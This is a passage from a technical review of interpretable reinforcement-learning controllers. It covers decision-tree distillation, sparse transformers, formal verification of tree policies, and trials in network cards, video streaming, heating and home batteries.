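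In Seaquest, players are supposed to rescue divers, but the game gives points for shooting enemies and none for picking up a diver. The network and the program copied from it therefore left the divers under water. Kohler and colleagues added one rule at the top of the program to send the submarine up whenever it has a diver. The share of games with at least one rescue rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

Their third edit was to Tennis, where no program of up to 64 nodes matched the teacher. They extracted one 32-node program for each side of the net and added a test to choose between them. The combined program outperformed the single 64-node program despite being hardly any larger, so at least part of the 64-node program's shortfall against the teacher must have come from the search.

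All of these edits were to small programs with clearly named variables. An editor also has to know the game well enough to recognise a bad rule and run the program after each edit, because one changed line can affect every later state.

### Letting a model choose the variables

Someone still has to decide which objects and relations to extract. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) hands this job to vision-language models, which accept both images and text. The method, iTRACE, works as follows:

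1. A model (GPT-4o) receives a description of the task and some sample images and lists the variables that a good decision needs. The program repeats the request 50 times and keeps the most common answer.
2. A second model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) writes code that computes these variables from an image after a segmentation program has divided it into regions. Out of 50 attempts, the program keeps the version whose outputs agree with the most others on 100 test images.
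3. The code is too slow for training, so a small network learns to imitate its output from 7,000 images. It is about 20,000 times faster.
4. Reinforcement learning trains a tree on the small network's output.

For the skiing game, the variables included the skier's position and horizontal speed, and the positions of the next gate and the nearest tree. In this game, a grid task and a highway simulation, the decision trees performed close to networks trained on pixels and better than ordinary networks trained on the same variables. The leaves of the decision trees contain linear functions, and nobody tested whether people could understand the models.

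iTRACE removes the human labelling but adds two sources of error. The small network was over 95% accurate on most yes-or-no variables and had low errors on all but one of the others. However, these figures compare the network with the generated code, not with the true state of the game. If the code mistakes a decoration for the skier, a network that repeats the mistake gets a perfect score. Some of the example images did contain such mistakes, including frames where the labels marked the skier as decoration. A majority vote does not rule them out, because many versions of the code can share the same error.

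### Trees over a network's own features

SILVER instead keeps the network's perception and fits a tree to the numbers the network computes. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) extended it to Atari games. The Ms. Pac-Man tree with 16 unnamed features comes from closely related work.

The method relies on Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its inputs. Suppose a network chooses "left" with probability 0.2 when given neither of two features, 0.5 when given only the first, 0.3 when given only the second, and 0.9 when given both. The first feature raises the probability by 0.3 if it is added before the second and by 0.6 if it is added after, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. The second raises it by 0.1 if added before the first and by 0.4 if added after, which averages 0.25. The two values sum to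 0.7, the full rise from 0.2 to 0.9.

SILVER uses these values to find states near the border between two actions:

1. A network compresses the last four frames into 16 features.
2. For many recorded states, a program computes the Shapley value of each feature.
3. It sorts the states into as many groups as there are actions, so that states with similar Shapley values are together.
4. For each pair of groups, it finds a state about equally far from both centres.
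5. It labels each of these states with the action that the original network takes there, and fits a tree to them.

The fifth step is RL-guided labelling. The original SILVER inferred the action from the nearest groups, which works for two actions but becomes ambiguous with more.

Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, which make 36 pairs of groups, so the tree learns from only 36 states. In a worked example, a second simple model fitted to such a set gives scores to only four of the nine actions, which suggests that the other five never appear among the labels. If so, a tree fitted to the same states could not choose those five either. One of the trees still slightly outscored the network it came from, so that network may not have played well.

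Fidelity again predicted return poorly. One surrogate for Ms. Pac-Man agreed with its network in 82.9% of states but played badly, while a tree for Road Runner agreed with its network in only 54.7% of states but outscored it.

SILVER can show which features separate one action from another near the boundary between them, but not what those features represent. Qian and Zhao plan to use vision-language models to obtain meaningful features. For now, the tree can replace the last part of the network but not the part that processes the image.

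### The extractor is still opaque

Even when a decision tree takes a list of named objects as input, a neural network usually produces that list. Suppose a car's tree brakes whenever the list includes a pedestrian within 20 metres, and the network mistakes a nearby pedestrian for a lamp post. The car does not brake. A proof that the tree always brakes for pedestrians remains valid, because it covers only what is on the list, and the list contains no pedestrian. Reading the tree would not reveal the danger either.

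A network acting directly on pixels may misperceive the pedestrian too. With a separate extractor, engineers can compare its list of objects with the image to find out whether perception or the decision failed. They can also test the extractor on its own and replace it with a better one. This makes faults easier to find, but only if somebody knows the true positions of the objects and tests the cases that matter.

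Another reply is that a policy can tolerate some errors. Delfosse and colleagues made their extractor miss 5% of objects and added random errors to the positions, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. Agents trained with these errors did about as well as before on every game except Kangaroo. But these agents used networks, not trees, to choose their actions. Random errors are also relatively harmless because the next frame may correct them, whereas an extractor that always misidentifies the same kind of object will repeat the error in later frames.

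Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, measured what a learned extractor costs. Their extractor learned from unlabelled game images to find objects and sort them into classes. They trained networks on its output and converted the networks into sets of if-then rules. The table gives average scores for the settings in which the rules did best with detected objects:

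| Game and input | Network | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, true objects | 19.0 | 15.0 |
| Pong, detected objects | 16.8 | 14.4 |
| Boxing, true objects | 93.0 | 91.2 |
| Boxing, detected objects | 65.0 | 51.8 |

In Boxing, replacing the network with rules lowers the score by only 1.8 points when the objects are correct. Switching to detected objects lowers the network's score by 28 points and the rules' score by 39, so most of the loss comes from perception rather than from the readable policy. In Pong, the extractor lowers the score only a little, at least in this setting. With a longer list of relations, the rules for detected objects scored −7.6, while the network they came from scored 16.8. Each figure is an average of only five episodes.

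The extractor harmed play most in Boxing, even though its detection score was highest there. In Pong it often missed the ball, yet the agents did well. A detection score counts how many objects the extractor finds and classifies correctly, but some errors affect the policy much more than others, so the score can't replace a test of the whole controller.

The extractor did worst on the skiing game. It correctly detected about four of every five objects but often classified trees as the player. Grandien and colleagues considered this performance too poor for training an agent. The extractor also did not extract the skier's orientation, which affects where the skier goes next.

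The extractor's training images came from an agent that moved at random. A skilled agent reaches parts of a game that a random one never does, and these may contain objects that were missing from those images. Behaviour cloning fails for a similar reason, and a similar remedy could work here, which is to collect new training images from the states that the controller visits.

The rules in this study were not very readable either. There were many, with long conditions, and when rules with different actions applied to the same state, a vote decided. Kohler and colleagues point to a more basic limit of object lists, which is that they can omit information the agent needs. Extractors may treat the walls in Ms. Pac-Man as background, though no agent can navigate the maze without them. In Seaquest, where every small policy failed in their 2025 comparison, no policy could react to the oxygen level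 if the list left it out.

### Can a language model be readable?

Single words mean more than single pixels, so a tree that tests whether a message contains "refund" is readable. But it easily makes mistakes, because "I don't want a refund" contains the same word. Meaning depends on how words combine, which large language models handle with billions of weights. A language model can write a short program to act as the controller, but this doesn't make the language model more readable.

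In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers at OpenAI tried to make the network itself simpler by training transformers, the type of network behind language models, with most of the weights forced to be zero. Each unit then has only a few connections, so a person can trace where a signal comes from and where it goes.

To find the part of the network responsible for a simple task, the researchers removed units until only those needed for the task remained. The remaining units and their connections form a circuit. Averaged over the tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary dense models with a similar pretraining loss, which means the models predicted text about equally well. When the researchers instead removed only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed, so the circuit was necessary for the task as well as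 sufficient.

For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller and easier to read but the predictions worse. Using a larger model improves both, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Today's leading language models are thousands of times larger. Even in a small model, small circuits for simple tasks leave most of the behaviour unexplained.

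One way to avoid this tradeoff might be to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. The researchers trained sparse models together with "bridges", linear maps that convert the internal values of one model into those of the other. A network that combines layers from both models must still predict text well. This keeps the dense model's abilities, but the dense model is then in control and the sparse model only explains it, so Rudin's objection to imitations applies to any part that does not match.

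A successor, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights instead of circuits. A weight can belong to many circuits and do something different in each, so a clear role in one task does not show what it does in general. The study tested a sparse model trained on code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a small dense language model. A substantial share of the non-zero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the dense ones, but understanding a whole sparse model would still mean reading millions of explanations.

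### Extracting code from a network

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed a more ambitious approach in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). A neural network would learn how to do a task but would not carry it out. Automated tools would extract what the network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. An AI system would then search for a proof that the code meets a formal specification, and a simple, trusted program would check the proof before the code could run. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so users would not have to trust the AI system that found it.

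This resembles VIPER, but it produces a program instead of a tree and works from a description of the network's internal workings instead of its recorded actions. The broadest direct test so far appears to be *Opening the AI Black Box* by Michaud, Liao, Tegmark and colleagues (2024). Their method trains a small recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries an internal state forward. It then simplifies the network, converts the internal state into whole numbers or a short list of possible states, searches for formulas that reproduce each step, and outputs a Python program.

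Binary addition shows why this can work. An adder that processes two numbers from right to left only has to store whether to carry a 1. It has two possible internal states, and each step receives one of four pairs of digits, so a table with eight rows describes the whole algorithm. A network may encode the carry across several units, but once the method has identified the two states, it can extract the rule.

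The method solved 32 of 62 such tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 failed. GPT-4, which tried to write the programs without a network to inspect, solved 30. This shows that an automated method can sometimes recover an algorithm from a network without having seen a human-written version of it.

The method may not scale to language models. Researchers chose these tasks because short algorithms exist for them, and the method still failed on almost half. Much of what a language model has learned, such as which of thousands of facts is relevant to a question, may have no short description. Extracted code as long as the network would be no easier to read, though a solver might still be able to check parts of it. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI systems to become good enough to automate the extraction, but better tools can find a short program only if one exists.

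Image tasks are also hard to specify. "Return the sum of two numbers" is easy to state formally, but "recognise a pedestrian in any weather" is not, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Even a perfect translation of an image network into code would not solve this problem.

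## What can be proved about a decision-tree controller?

Exact properties are much easier to state when a tree's inputs are positions and speeds rather than pixels. For example, "the pole never leans more than 12 degrees" is a condition on one variable. The simplest proofs concern a single decision. Proofs about a whole run are harder because they also need a model of the machine the tree controls.

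### How far a state can shift before the action changes

Since each leaf of an axis-aligned tree takes one action throughout its box of states, a small shift in the state often changes nothing. A tree's robustness in a given state is how far the state can shift, for example through sensor errors, before the action changes. Bastani and colleagues measure the shift by the largest change in any one variable, so a shift of 0.1 lets every variable move by up to 0.1 at once. For an axis-aligned tree, the calculation is short:

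1. Take a leaf with a different action. For each variable, find the gap between the state's value and the range that the leaf's box covers. The gap is zero if the value already lies in that range.
2. The largest gap is the distance to the box.
3. Repeat this for every leaf with a different action, and keep the smallest distance.

Suppose the state is (0.2, 0.5) and a leaf with a different action covers the box x₁ > 0.6 and x₂ ≤ 0.4. To enter that box, x₁ must rise by 0.4 and x₂ must fall by 0.1. Both can change at once, so the distance is the larger of the two changes, 0.4. If no leaf with a different action is closer, sensor errors below 0.4 cannot change the action.

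For five random states, Bastani and colleagues measured the distance to the nearest state where VIPER's 769-node Pong tree would choose a different action, and found distances between 0.5 and 2.8. They solved a small optimisation problem for each leaf, but they could have calculated the distances directly from the gaps between the state and each leaf's range on each variable. With 385 leaves and seven variables, there are fewer than 3,000 gaps per state. Trees with oblique tests do require optimisation, because their regions have slanted sides.

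A robust tree can still choose the wrong action. For example, a tree with a single leaf takes the same action in every state, so it is perfectly robust but usually useless as a controller.

### The same question for a network

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard such questions are for different models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. In the table, "fast" means the time grows only polynomially with the size of the model. Decision diagrams generalise trees by allowing branches to rejoin.

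| Question about a model | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs change the output? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Do these particular inputs settle the output by themselves? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Can some set of at most k inputs settle the output? | NP-complete | Fast | Probably harder still |
| With some inputs fixed, how many cases get a "yes"? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

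The top row is robustness again, measured by the number of changed inputs instead of a distance. For networks, no known algorithm solves this quickly in every case. The bottom row is easy for trees because a program can count the "yes" cases by adding up how many reach each "yes" leaf. If the path to a leaf tests three of ten binary inputs, exactly 2⁷ = 128 of the 1,024 possible cases reach it. A linear model has no such shortcut, because its inputs can combine in many ways to reach the threshold.

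Barceló and colleagues call one class of models more interpretable than another if such questions are easier to answer for it, though they do not claim that this is the right definition. By this definition, trees and linear models are both more interpretable than networks, but neither is more interpretable than the other on every question. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the approach to questions about a model's overall logic. The results describe worst cases, so a particular network may be easy to analyse. They also concern how easily a computer can analyse a model, not how easily a person can read it.

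### A paddle that never misses

A proof about a whole run has to cover the closed loop, which is the controller and its environment together. Bastani and colleagues had no equations for Atari Pong, so they built a simpler game in which a ball bounces off the top and sides of a screen and a paddle at the bottom must return it. The state is the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's position.

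In any small region of states, the tree takes one action and the ball either flies straight or bounces, so the next state is a linear function of the current one. The proof uses this as follows:

1. For each step, write down a rule for every region: if the state is in this region, the next state is this linear function of it.
2. Require the ball to start in the upper half of the screen.
3. Require it not to return there within 40 steps.
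4. Ask Z3, a logic solver, whether any numbers satisfy all these conditions.

If none do, the ball comes back to the upper half, where the same argument applies, so the paddle never misses. This kind of repeating guarantee is called an invariant. Forty steps are enough because the screen is 20 units high and the ball moves at least one unit vertically per step. Without that minimum speed, a round trip could take arbitrarily long.

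The tree had 31 nodes and had played perfectly in tests, but Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues found that they could fix this either by adding a test at the top of the tree that chose a safer action in the faulty region or by lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. With either repair, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the controller never loses.

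The network that the tree had copied did not fail from this starting point. Nobody could say whether it failed from others.

### Ten steps of cart-pole

For cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues had no comparable invariant. Their tree, which had a single test, had to drive the cart to the right without letting the pole fall. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up for the first ten steps if all four state variables start between −0.05 and 0.05.

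The proof doesn't cover the other 190 steps of the episode. Even for the first ten, it replaces the nonlinear equations of motion with linear ones. The two agree closely while the pole is nearly upright, but the proof doesn't bound the difference, so strictly it applies only to the linear model.

Longer proofs usually avoid putting all the steps into one formula. They instead follow the set of all states that the controller could have reached, one step at a time, which is called reachability analysis. The three-leaf tree from the earlier sections shows the idea. It pushes a machine 0.5 towards its target whenever the distance x is more than 0.25 in either direction. Suppose x can start anywhere from −1 to 1:

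- The low values all rise by 0.5, the high values fall by 0.5, and the middle ones stay. After one step, x must be between −0.5 and 0.5.
- After the next step, it must be between −0.25 and 0.25.
- A further step adds no new values, so the machine stays in this range forever.

The last line is a fixpoint, and it turns a calculation about three steps into a proof for all time.

With several variables, the set becomes harder to describe. A step may turn a box into a slanted shape, and the program has to draw a larger box around it. The extra states may include dangerous ones that the machine can never reach, so a verdict of "unsafe" may be a false alarm, although a verdict of "safe" is still a proof. The boxes can also multiply, because each test that cuts through a box splits it in two. In the worst case, a tree with eight leaves produces 8¹⁰ boxes, or about a billion, after ten steps.

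### Failures that tests miss

König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, used this method to check cart-pole trees over 200 steps. They used VIPER to train 21 trees, with limits of 2 to 128 leaves, on the standard task, in which the cart must also stay on its track. They could not prove any of the trees safe, and simulations from 100 million random starting states found real failures in 20 of them.

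They looked more closely at three VIPER trees with nearly perfect returns. One of these, with a depth of 10, failed from only 12 of the 100 million starting states. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of catching such a failure. All three trees passed a check of the first ten steps, so the short proof from 2018 would not have exposed the problem either. The 2018 tree had a different task, and these results do not show that it fails.

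König and colleagues then used the verifier to improve trees trained with SYMPOL:

1. Find a set of states in which the tree breaks the safety condition.
2. Trace it back ten steps, to states from which the tree might still have avoided the failure.
3. Continue training, with about half of the episodes starting from those earlier states.
4. Verify the new tree, and keep it if its proof reaches at least as far.

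This automates what Bastani and colleagues did by hand in the toy game. On cart-pole, the average number of proved steps rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7. The same loop with ordinary starting states reached at least 85.2, so much of the gain came from further training and checking. The average return fell from 496 to 423, possibly because the extra training used episodes of 200 steps while the return is measured over 500. No tree reached 200 proved steps, and in 40 of 48 runs the verifier ran out of memory first.

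Some of the shortfall may also come from false alarms. When König and colleagues cut the relevant starting states into smaller boxes, the first alarm came later in 16 of 21 cases.

The method worked better on the continuous version of MountainCar, which has only two state variables. None of the original trees reached the goal within 200 steps from every standard starting position. After at most five rounds, 53 of 60 runs produced a tree that provably does, and the average return also rose.

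### What happens between the steps

A controller checks the state at intervals, but a real machine keeps moving in between. A drone could leave a safe corridor and return before the next check, and a proof that considers only the checks would miss this. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, developed a method that covers the time between them:

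1. Begin with the set of all possible starting states.
2. Send the set down the tree, and cut it wherever a test divides it. Each piece then has a single action.
3. For each piece, enclose every state that the machine passes through until the next check.
4. Make sure that none of these states is forbidden.
5. Return to step 2 with the states that are possible at the next check.

They describe the sets with Taylor models, which are polynomials with a margin of error, such as x² − x + 1 ± 0.5. The margin covers the difference between the polynomial and the true motion. VIPER's proof used linear equations and did not account for how they differed from the true motion.

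In the largest test, a tree with 177 nodes steered a simulated drone along a corridor, and the method proved that the drone always stays inside and reaches the end. A general-purpose tool for systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switches failed even on the much smaller cart-pole tree, because it got stuck the first time it had to cut a set.

That cart-pole tree has only two tests. It pushes left if the pole leans left by more than a small amount or is turning left fast enough, and otherwise pushes right. Schilling and colleagues proved that the pole stays within 0.06 radians of upright (they write degrees, but their equations use radians). Because the analysis reached a fixpoint, they conclude that the tree balances the pole forever. But the fixpoint covers only the pole's angle and angular velocity, so the cart could still run off the end of its track, which counts as a failure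 in the standard task.

The difficulty of verification depended less on the number of nodes than on how often the set of possible states straddled a threshold. A preliminary attempt failed to verify a controller that starts with the pole hanging down.

### Proving that the pole comes to rest

A controller is stable around a target if every state close enough to the target eventually settles there. A safe controller is not necessarily stable. The three-leaf tree provably keeps the machine within 0.25 of its target, but it does not move a machine that is at 0.2.

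The standard proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always falling as the machine moves. For example, if a linear leaf halves x at each step, x² falls by three quarters each time, so x approaches zero.

The first cart-pole tree that Bastani and colleagues tried was not stable, and neither was the teacher it copied, because the reward only required the pole to stay up. They then copied a different teacher, a standard engineering method that computes control rules from the equations of motion. The new tree had one test and two linear leaves.

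Near the upright position only one leaf is in control, so the tree acts as a linear policy there. A solver looks for a suitable Lyapunov function and the largest region in which the function's value always decreases as the system moves. To do this, it proves that certain polynomials are never negative by writing them as sums of squares. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² can't be negative because it equals (x − y)² + y².

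The solver took 3.9 seconds. The resulting region includes every state in which all four variables are within 0.03 of zero. The usual starting states go up to 0.05, so this range does not cover all of them. The proof also does not account for the error in its polynomial approximation of the motion.

The argument has a further gap. Bastani and colleagues take the overlap between the linear policy's stable region and the leaf's box. A machine that starts in this overlap could leave the box on its way to the target, and then the other leaf would take over. Ruling this out requires that the region in which the Lyapunov function is below some fixed value fit entirely inside the box.

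### What no program can decide

Schilling and colleagues also proved that no program can decide, for every tree and every environment, whether the controlled machine will eventually reach its goal. This is true even if each action only adds fixed amounts to the state variables.

The proof uses a decision tree to run a computer program. One variable holds the current line number, and two others serve as counters. The tree first finds the current line by testing the line number. For example, if line 3 is "if counter A is zero, go to line 7", the tree then tests whether A ≤ 0. If so, a leaf adds 4 to the line number; otherwise, another leaf adds 1. Instructions that raise or lower a counter become leaves that add or subtract 1. The "stop" instruction sets the line number to 0, which is the goal.

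Machines with two counters can carry out any computation, so a method that always predicted whether the tree reaches its goal could also predict whether any given program stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no such method exists.

With a limit on the number of steps, the problem is decidable but PSPACE-complete, and so at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Schilling and colleagues point out that neural networks in a closed loop can also simulate any computer. Trees' theoretical advantage over networks for single decisions therefore does not extend to runs of unlimited length.

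A proof is still possible for a particular controller. The toy Pong game has an invariant, and the cart-pole analysis reached a fixpoint. Another approach groups states according to a few conditions, such as whether the pole leans right, and records which groups can lead to which. If no chain of groups leads from a starting state to a failure, the controller is safe forever. In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024) extended this approach from networks to policies that combine many trees.

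### How trees compare with networks

In 2018, Bastani and colleagues compared their robustness calculation for a decision tree with Reluplex, then a leading verifier for neural networks. They ran Reluplex on a network trained on the same seven Pong variables as the tree. Reluplex needed 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four of the five states and had no answer for the fifth after an hour. Their calculation on the tree took less than 2.9 seconds for each state and gave more precise answers.

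Those timings are now mostly out of date, since many newer methods can verify networks in a closed loop. One group uses intervals. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, for example, 2x − y must lie between −1 and 2. *Interval reachability of nonlinear dynamical systems with neural network controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) combines such bounds on a network's output with bounds on the machine's motion. Intervals are quick to compute but can be much too wide, because they ignore how the variables depend on each other.

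For the drone test, an earlier group had verified the network that the tree copied, but had to divide the starting states into 16 parts, each of which took between 10 and 59 minutes. Schilling and colleagues verified the tree for all the starting states at once. Their text gives the time as 6.5 minutes and their table as 84 seconds. The network's times date from 2019, so these figures also don't show how verifying a tree compares with verifying a network using current tools.

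Trees can also be harder to analyze than networks. A network usually gives similar states similar actions, which keeps the set of possible states together. A tree may push left in one state and right in a similar one, so the set splits and each part needs its own analysis. Counterexamples can help repair networks as well as trees, and König and colleagues cite several methods that do this for networks. The clearest remaining advantage of an axis-aligned tree is that a program can split a box of states exactly along the tree's tests.

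Systems with several networks are even harder to verify. Farooq and Iqbal called direct verification of their networks intractable and analysed decision trees instead (*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, 2026).

### A proof about the tree does not cover the network

Farooq and Iqbal studied teams of simulated drones that exchange messages while searching for three targets on a 20 × 20 grid. They fitted a tree to 100,000 recorded decisions from each drone's network. With five drones, each tree had about 1,800 tests and agreed with its network in 97.9% of held-out states. Without hand-designed inputs such as the distance to the nearest target, agreement was only 78.2%.

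They then used a model checker to compute the probabilities of 18 events and compared each with a required level. The team met 16 of the 18 requirements, including all five for safety. The probability of a collision was 0.3%, below the 1% limit. The team missed the requirements for capturing all three targets in time (43.8%, with 50% required) and for dividing up the roles (68.8%, with 75% required).

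These are estimates rather than proofs. The whole team has too many possible states to check at once, so Farooq and Iqbal checked the drones in pairs and added up the collision probabilities, which can only overstate the total. But they replaced the other drones with statistics from 1,000 recorded runs, which could put each pair's probability off by an estimated 0.08 percentage points. Across the 21 pairs in a team of seven drones, the total could be off by 1.68 points. That error alone is larger than the 1% limit, though they write that the risk would still be well below it.

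The networks remain in control of the drones, so the results also have to carry over from the trees. Farooq and Iqbal give a worst-case bound:

risk with the network ≤ risk with the tree + number of steps × share of disagreements.

With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, the bound is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. To keep the bound below 1%, the tree and the network would have to agree in more than 99.996% of states.

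Farooq and Iqbal recognised this and simulated the networks directly. Collisions occurred in 0.2% of episodes, close to the 0.3% computed for the trees. However, the real evidence about the networks is therefore the simulation, which could have been run without any trees. Like other tests, it may also miss very rare failures.

A proof about a tree also holds for a neural network if the two policies are identical. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) converts a network into a tree that computes exactly the same actions. A distilled tree only approximates the network, so a proof about it can be relied on only if the tree itself controls the machine.

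### When the machine differs from the model

Even then, the proof covers only the modelled machine and the stated starting states and number of steps. If a network extracts the tree's inputs from a camera image, the proof also assumes those inputs are correct.

A small modelling error can break a guarantee. The proof for the three-leaf tree was based on each push moving the machine by 0.5. If the real motor is 20% stronger, each push moves the machine by 0.6. A machine at x = 0.26 then moves to −0.34, and the next push returns it to 0.26. It repeats this forever and never comes within 0.25 of its target, even though the proof is correct for the weaker motor.

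The designer can fix this by proving the property for a range of motors. With a motor up to 20% weaker or stronger than expected, each push changes x by between 0.4 and 0.6. If the tree's thresholds are moved to −0.3 and 0.3, a machine just above 0.3 lands no lower than −0.3, so it cannot overshoot far enough to trigger the opposite push. From anywhere between −1 and 1, the machine comes within 0.3 of the target in at most two steps and stays there. This distance is slightly larger than before, but the guarantee holds for every motor in the range.

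## Where have transparent controllers replaced networks in practice?

Few researchers have tested transparent controllers on real equipment, although such tests can reveal where a machine differs from its model. The best-documented cases are prototypes and trials rather than machines in everyday service. The one that came closest to service used trees because they run fast, not because people can read them.

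### Trees on a network card

In a data centre, thousands of data transfers, called flows, share the same links. If they all send too fast, queues build up and the switches drop data. A congestion controller prevents this by adjusting the rate of each flow. Fuhrer, Shpigelman and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Reinforcement Learning Datacenter Congestion Control in NVIDIA NICs*, started from a neural network trained in simulation. The network takes as input its own previous action and a measure that combines the flow's delay with its sending rate. It outputs a factor that multiplies the rate, so 0.9 cuts the rate by 10%.

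The controller has to run on the network card and decide within about 2 microseconds. The card's processor has a few hundred bytes of memory and no floating-point arithmetic, while the original neural network has 2,753 weights. A smaller version with whole-number weights still took 450 microseconds per decision. Fuhrer and colleagues then replaced the neural network's internal memory with a short window of recent inputs, which cut the time to 17 microseconds. Finally, they distilled it into at most ten trees, each up to four levels deep, whose outputs are added, and this cut the time to 0.9 microseconds.

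Tests on seven real cards show how much the delay matters. The figures are the share of the link's capacity that carried useful data:

| Flows | Network (17 µs) | Trees (0.9 µs) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| 128 | 0.39 | 0.85 |

With 16 flows the network does slightly better than the trees, but with more flows it reacts too late. In a simulator where both policies had the same decision time, their results were almost identical. The trees' advantage on the cards therefore comes from speed rather than a better rule.

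Fuhrer and colleagues also ran the trees on a live cluster of 64 machines, against two hand-written algorithms, DCQCN and Swift. When many machines sent data to one, DCQCN carried slightly more data than the trees, but with much longer delays. When every machine sent to every other, the trees carried more data than either algorithm, with shorter delays. The comparison with Swift is weaker because Fuhrer and colleagues had to write their own version of it. This trial on production hardware went further than most work in this field, but it does not show that any data centre relies on the trees.

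A single small tree, which a person might have followed, performed poorly. To understand the final policy, Fuhrer and colleagues fed it nine combinations of past and present congestion and recorded its outputs, so the case doesn't show that anyone read a tree. The same method would have worked on the neural network. They found, for instance, that when an under-used link reaches its target, the policy cuts the rate by 8%, probably because other flows are speeding up too.

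### A video controller that people read and repaired

*Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents Metis, a system designed to produce controllers that are both fast and readable. Metis copies networks into trees with VIPER's weighted sampling and then prunes the trees. One of the networks it copies, Pensieve, sets the picture quality of streamed video by picking one of six bitrates for every four seconds of video. It bases the choice on variables such as the previous bitrate, recent download speeds and the amount of video in the buffer. On recordings of 455 real connections, the tree's average quality score was within 0.6% of the network's.

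Replacing Pensieve's network with the tree also cut the delay it added to loading the web page from 9.4 seconds to 0.06 seconds on a typical connection in the recordings. The network had added 1,370 kilobytes to the page. A second teacher, AuTO, schedules traffic in a data centre and took 62 milliseconds per decision, by which time many short transfers had finished. The tree trained to imitate AuTO was 27 times as fast and lost less than 2% in performance. Meng and colleagues ran a prototype of it on a programmable network card.

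Unlike the NVIDIA team, Meng and colleagues also read part of a tree, and they used what they found to improve the network. The top two layers of the Pensieve tree sort states by the previous bitrate, which existing hand-written methods did not do, so they changed the network to feed the previous bitrate directly into its last layer. The new network scored 5.1% higher on average. Both designs can represent the same policies, so the gain came from making a good policy easier to find in training.

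The tree also made a fault easier to repair. Pensieve hardly ever chose two of the middle bitrates. On a steady connection of 3,000 kilobits per second, the best choice is always 2,850, but the network chose it only 0.4% of the time and kept switching between 1,850 and 4,300. The tree copied this behaviour. Counting the chosen bitrates was enough to find the fault, and earlier researchers had already noticed it. To fix it, Meng and colleagues repeated the rare examples of the two bitrates in the tree's training data until each bitrate made up about 1% of the data, then fitted the tree again. The repaired tree scored about 1% higher than the network. Retraining the network would have taken hours or days and might not have fixed the fault.

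### Checking every leaf of a heating controller

*Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (An, Ding and Du, 2024) replaces a heating and cooling controller with a decision tree, mainly so that properties of the controller's behavior can be proved. In the original controller, a network predicts the room temperature and a random search looks for good thermostat settings. Because the search is random, the same weather can lead to different settings. At one point in a simulated day, the controller had more than a 10% chance of choosing each of 15 °C and 22 °C. An and colleagues ran the search many times for each recorded state and trained the tree on the most frequent choice. The tree's six variables are the room temperature, four measures of the weather and the number of people in the room.

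The tree for Pittsburgh has 1,199 nodes and the one for Tucson has 3,291, far too many for a person to read. A program can still check that every leaf sets the thermostat above the room's temperature when the room is too cold and below it when the room is too warm. In the Tucson tree, 88 of the 1,646 leaves failed the check for cold rooms, and the program changed the setting in each to the middle of the comfort range. Editing a leaf affects only the states that reach it, whereas changing one weight in a network may alter its decisions everywhere.

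The guarantee covers only the direction of the setting, not whether the room becomes comfortable. An and colleagues estimated that a room that is already comfortable has a 95% chance of staying so for one 15-minute step. They argue that checking one step is equivalent to checking many, but if each step carried an independent 5% risk, the chance of staying comfortable for two hours would be only 66%.

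An and colleagues tested the trees only in simulation, not in a real building. Over a simulated January, the trees saved 150 kWh in Pittsburgh and 72 kWh in Tucson compared with the building's default controller. The best earlier learned controller saved 130 kWh and 33 kWh. An and colleagues report 68% higher savings, which appears to be the average of a 15% gain in Pittsburgh and a 121% gain in Tucson. Total savings across the two cities were 37% higher.

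### A 48-day trial with home batteries

For *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning*, Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024) built the electrical circuits of four houses, with real batteries, solar panels and meters. Electric heaters imitated the electricity use of the household and a charging car. Every 15 minutes, a controller set the power of the battery and the car charger to lower the bill under hourly prices.

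The decision trees came from TreeC, a method that searches for trees in a simulator instead of copying a network. It tried a million candidates, using data from January to March, and kept the best. Each house had one tree for the battery and one for the charger. The trees' variables were household consumption, solar output, the charge of both batteries, the hour, the day of the week, the electricity price and the price relative to the day's lowest. Ruddick and colleagues wanted a control strategy people could interpret, and they pruned the trees as long as this worsened the simulated result by no more than 1%.

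They compared the trees with three alternatives:

- simple rules, which store surplus solar power in the battery and charge the car immediately at full power
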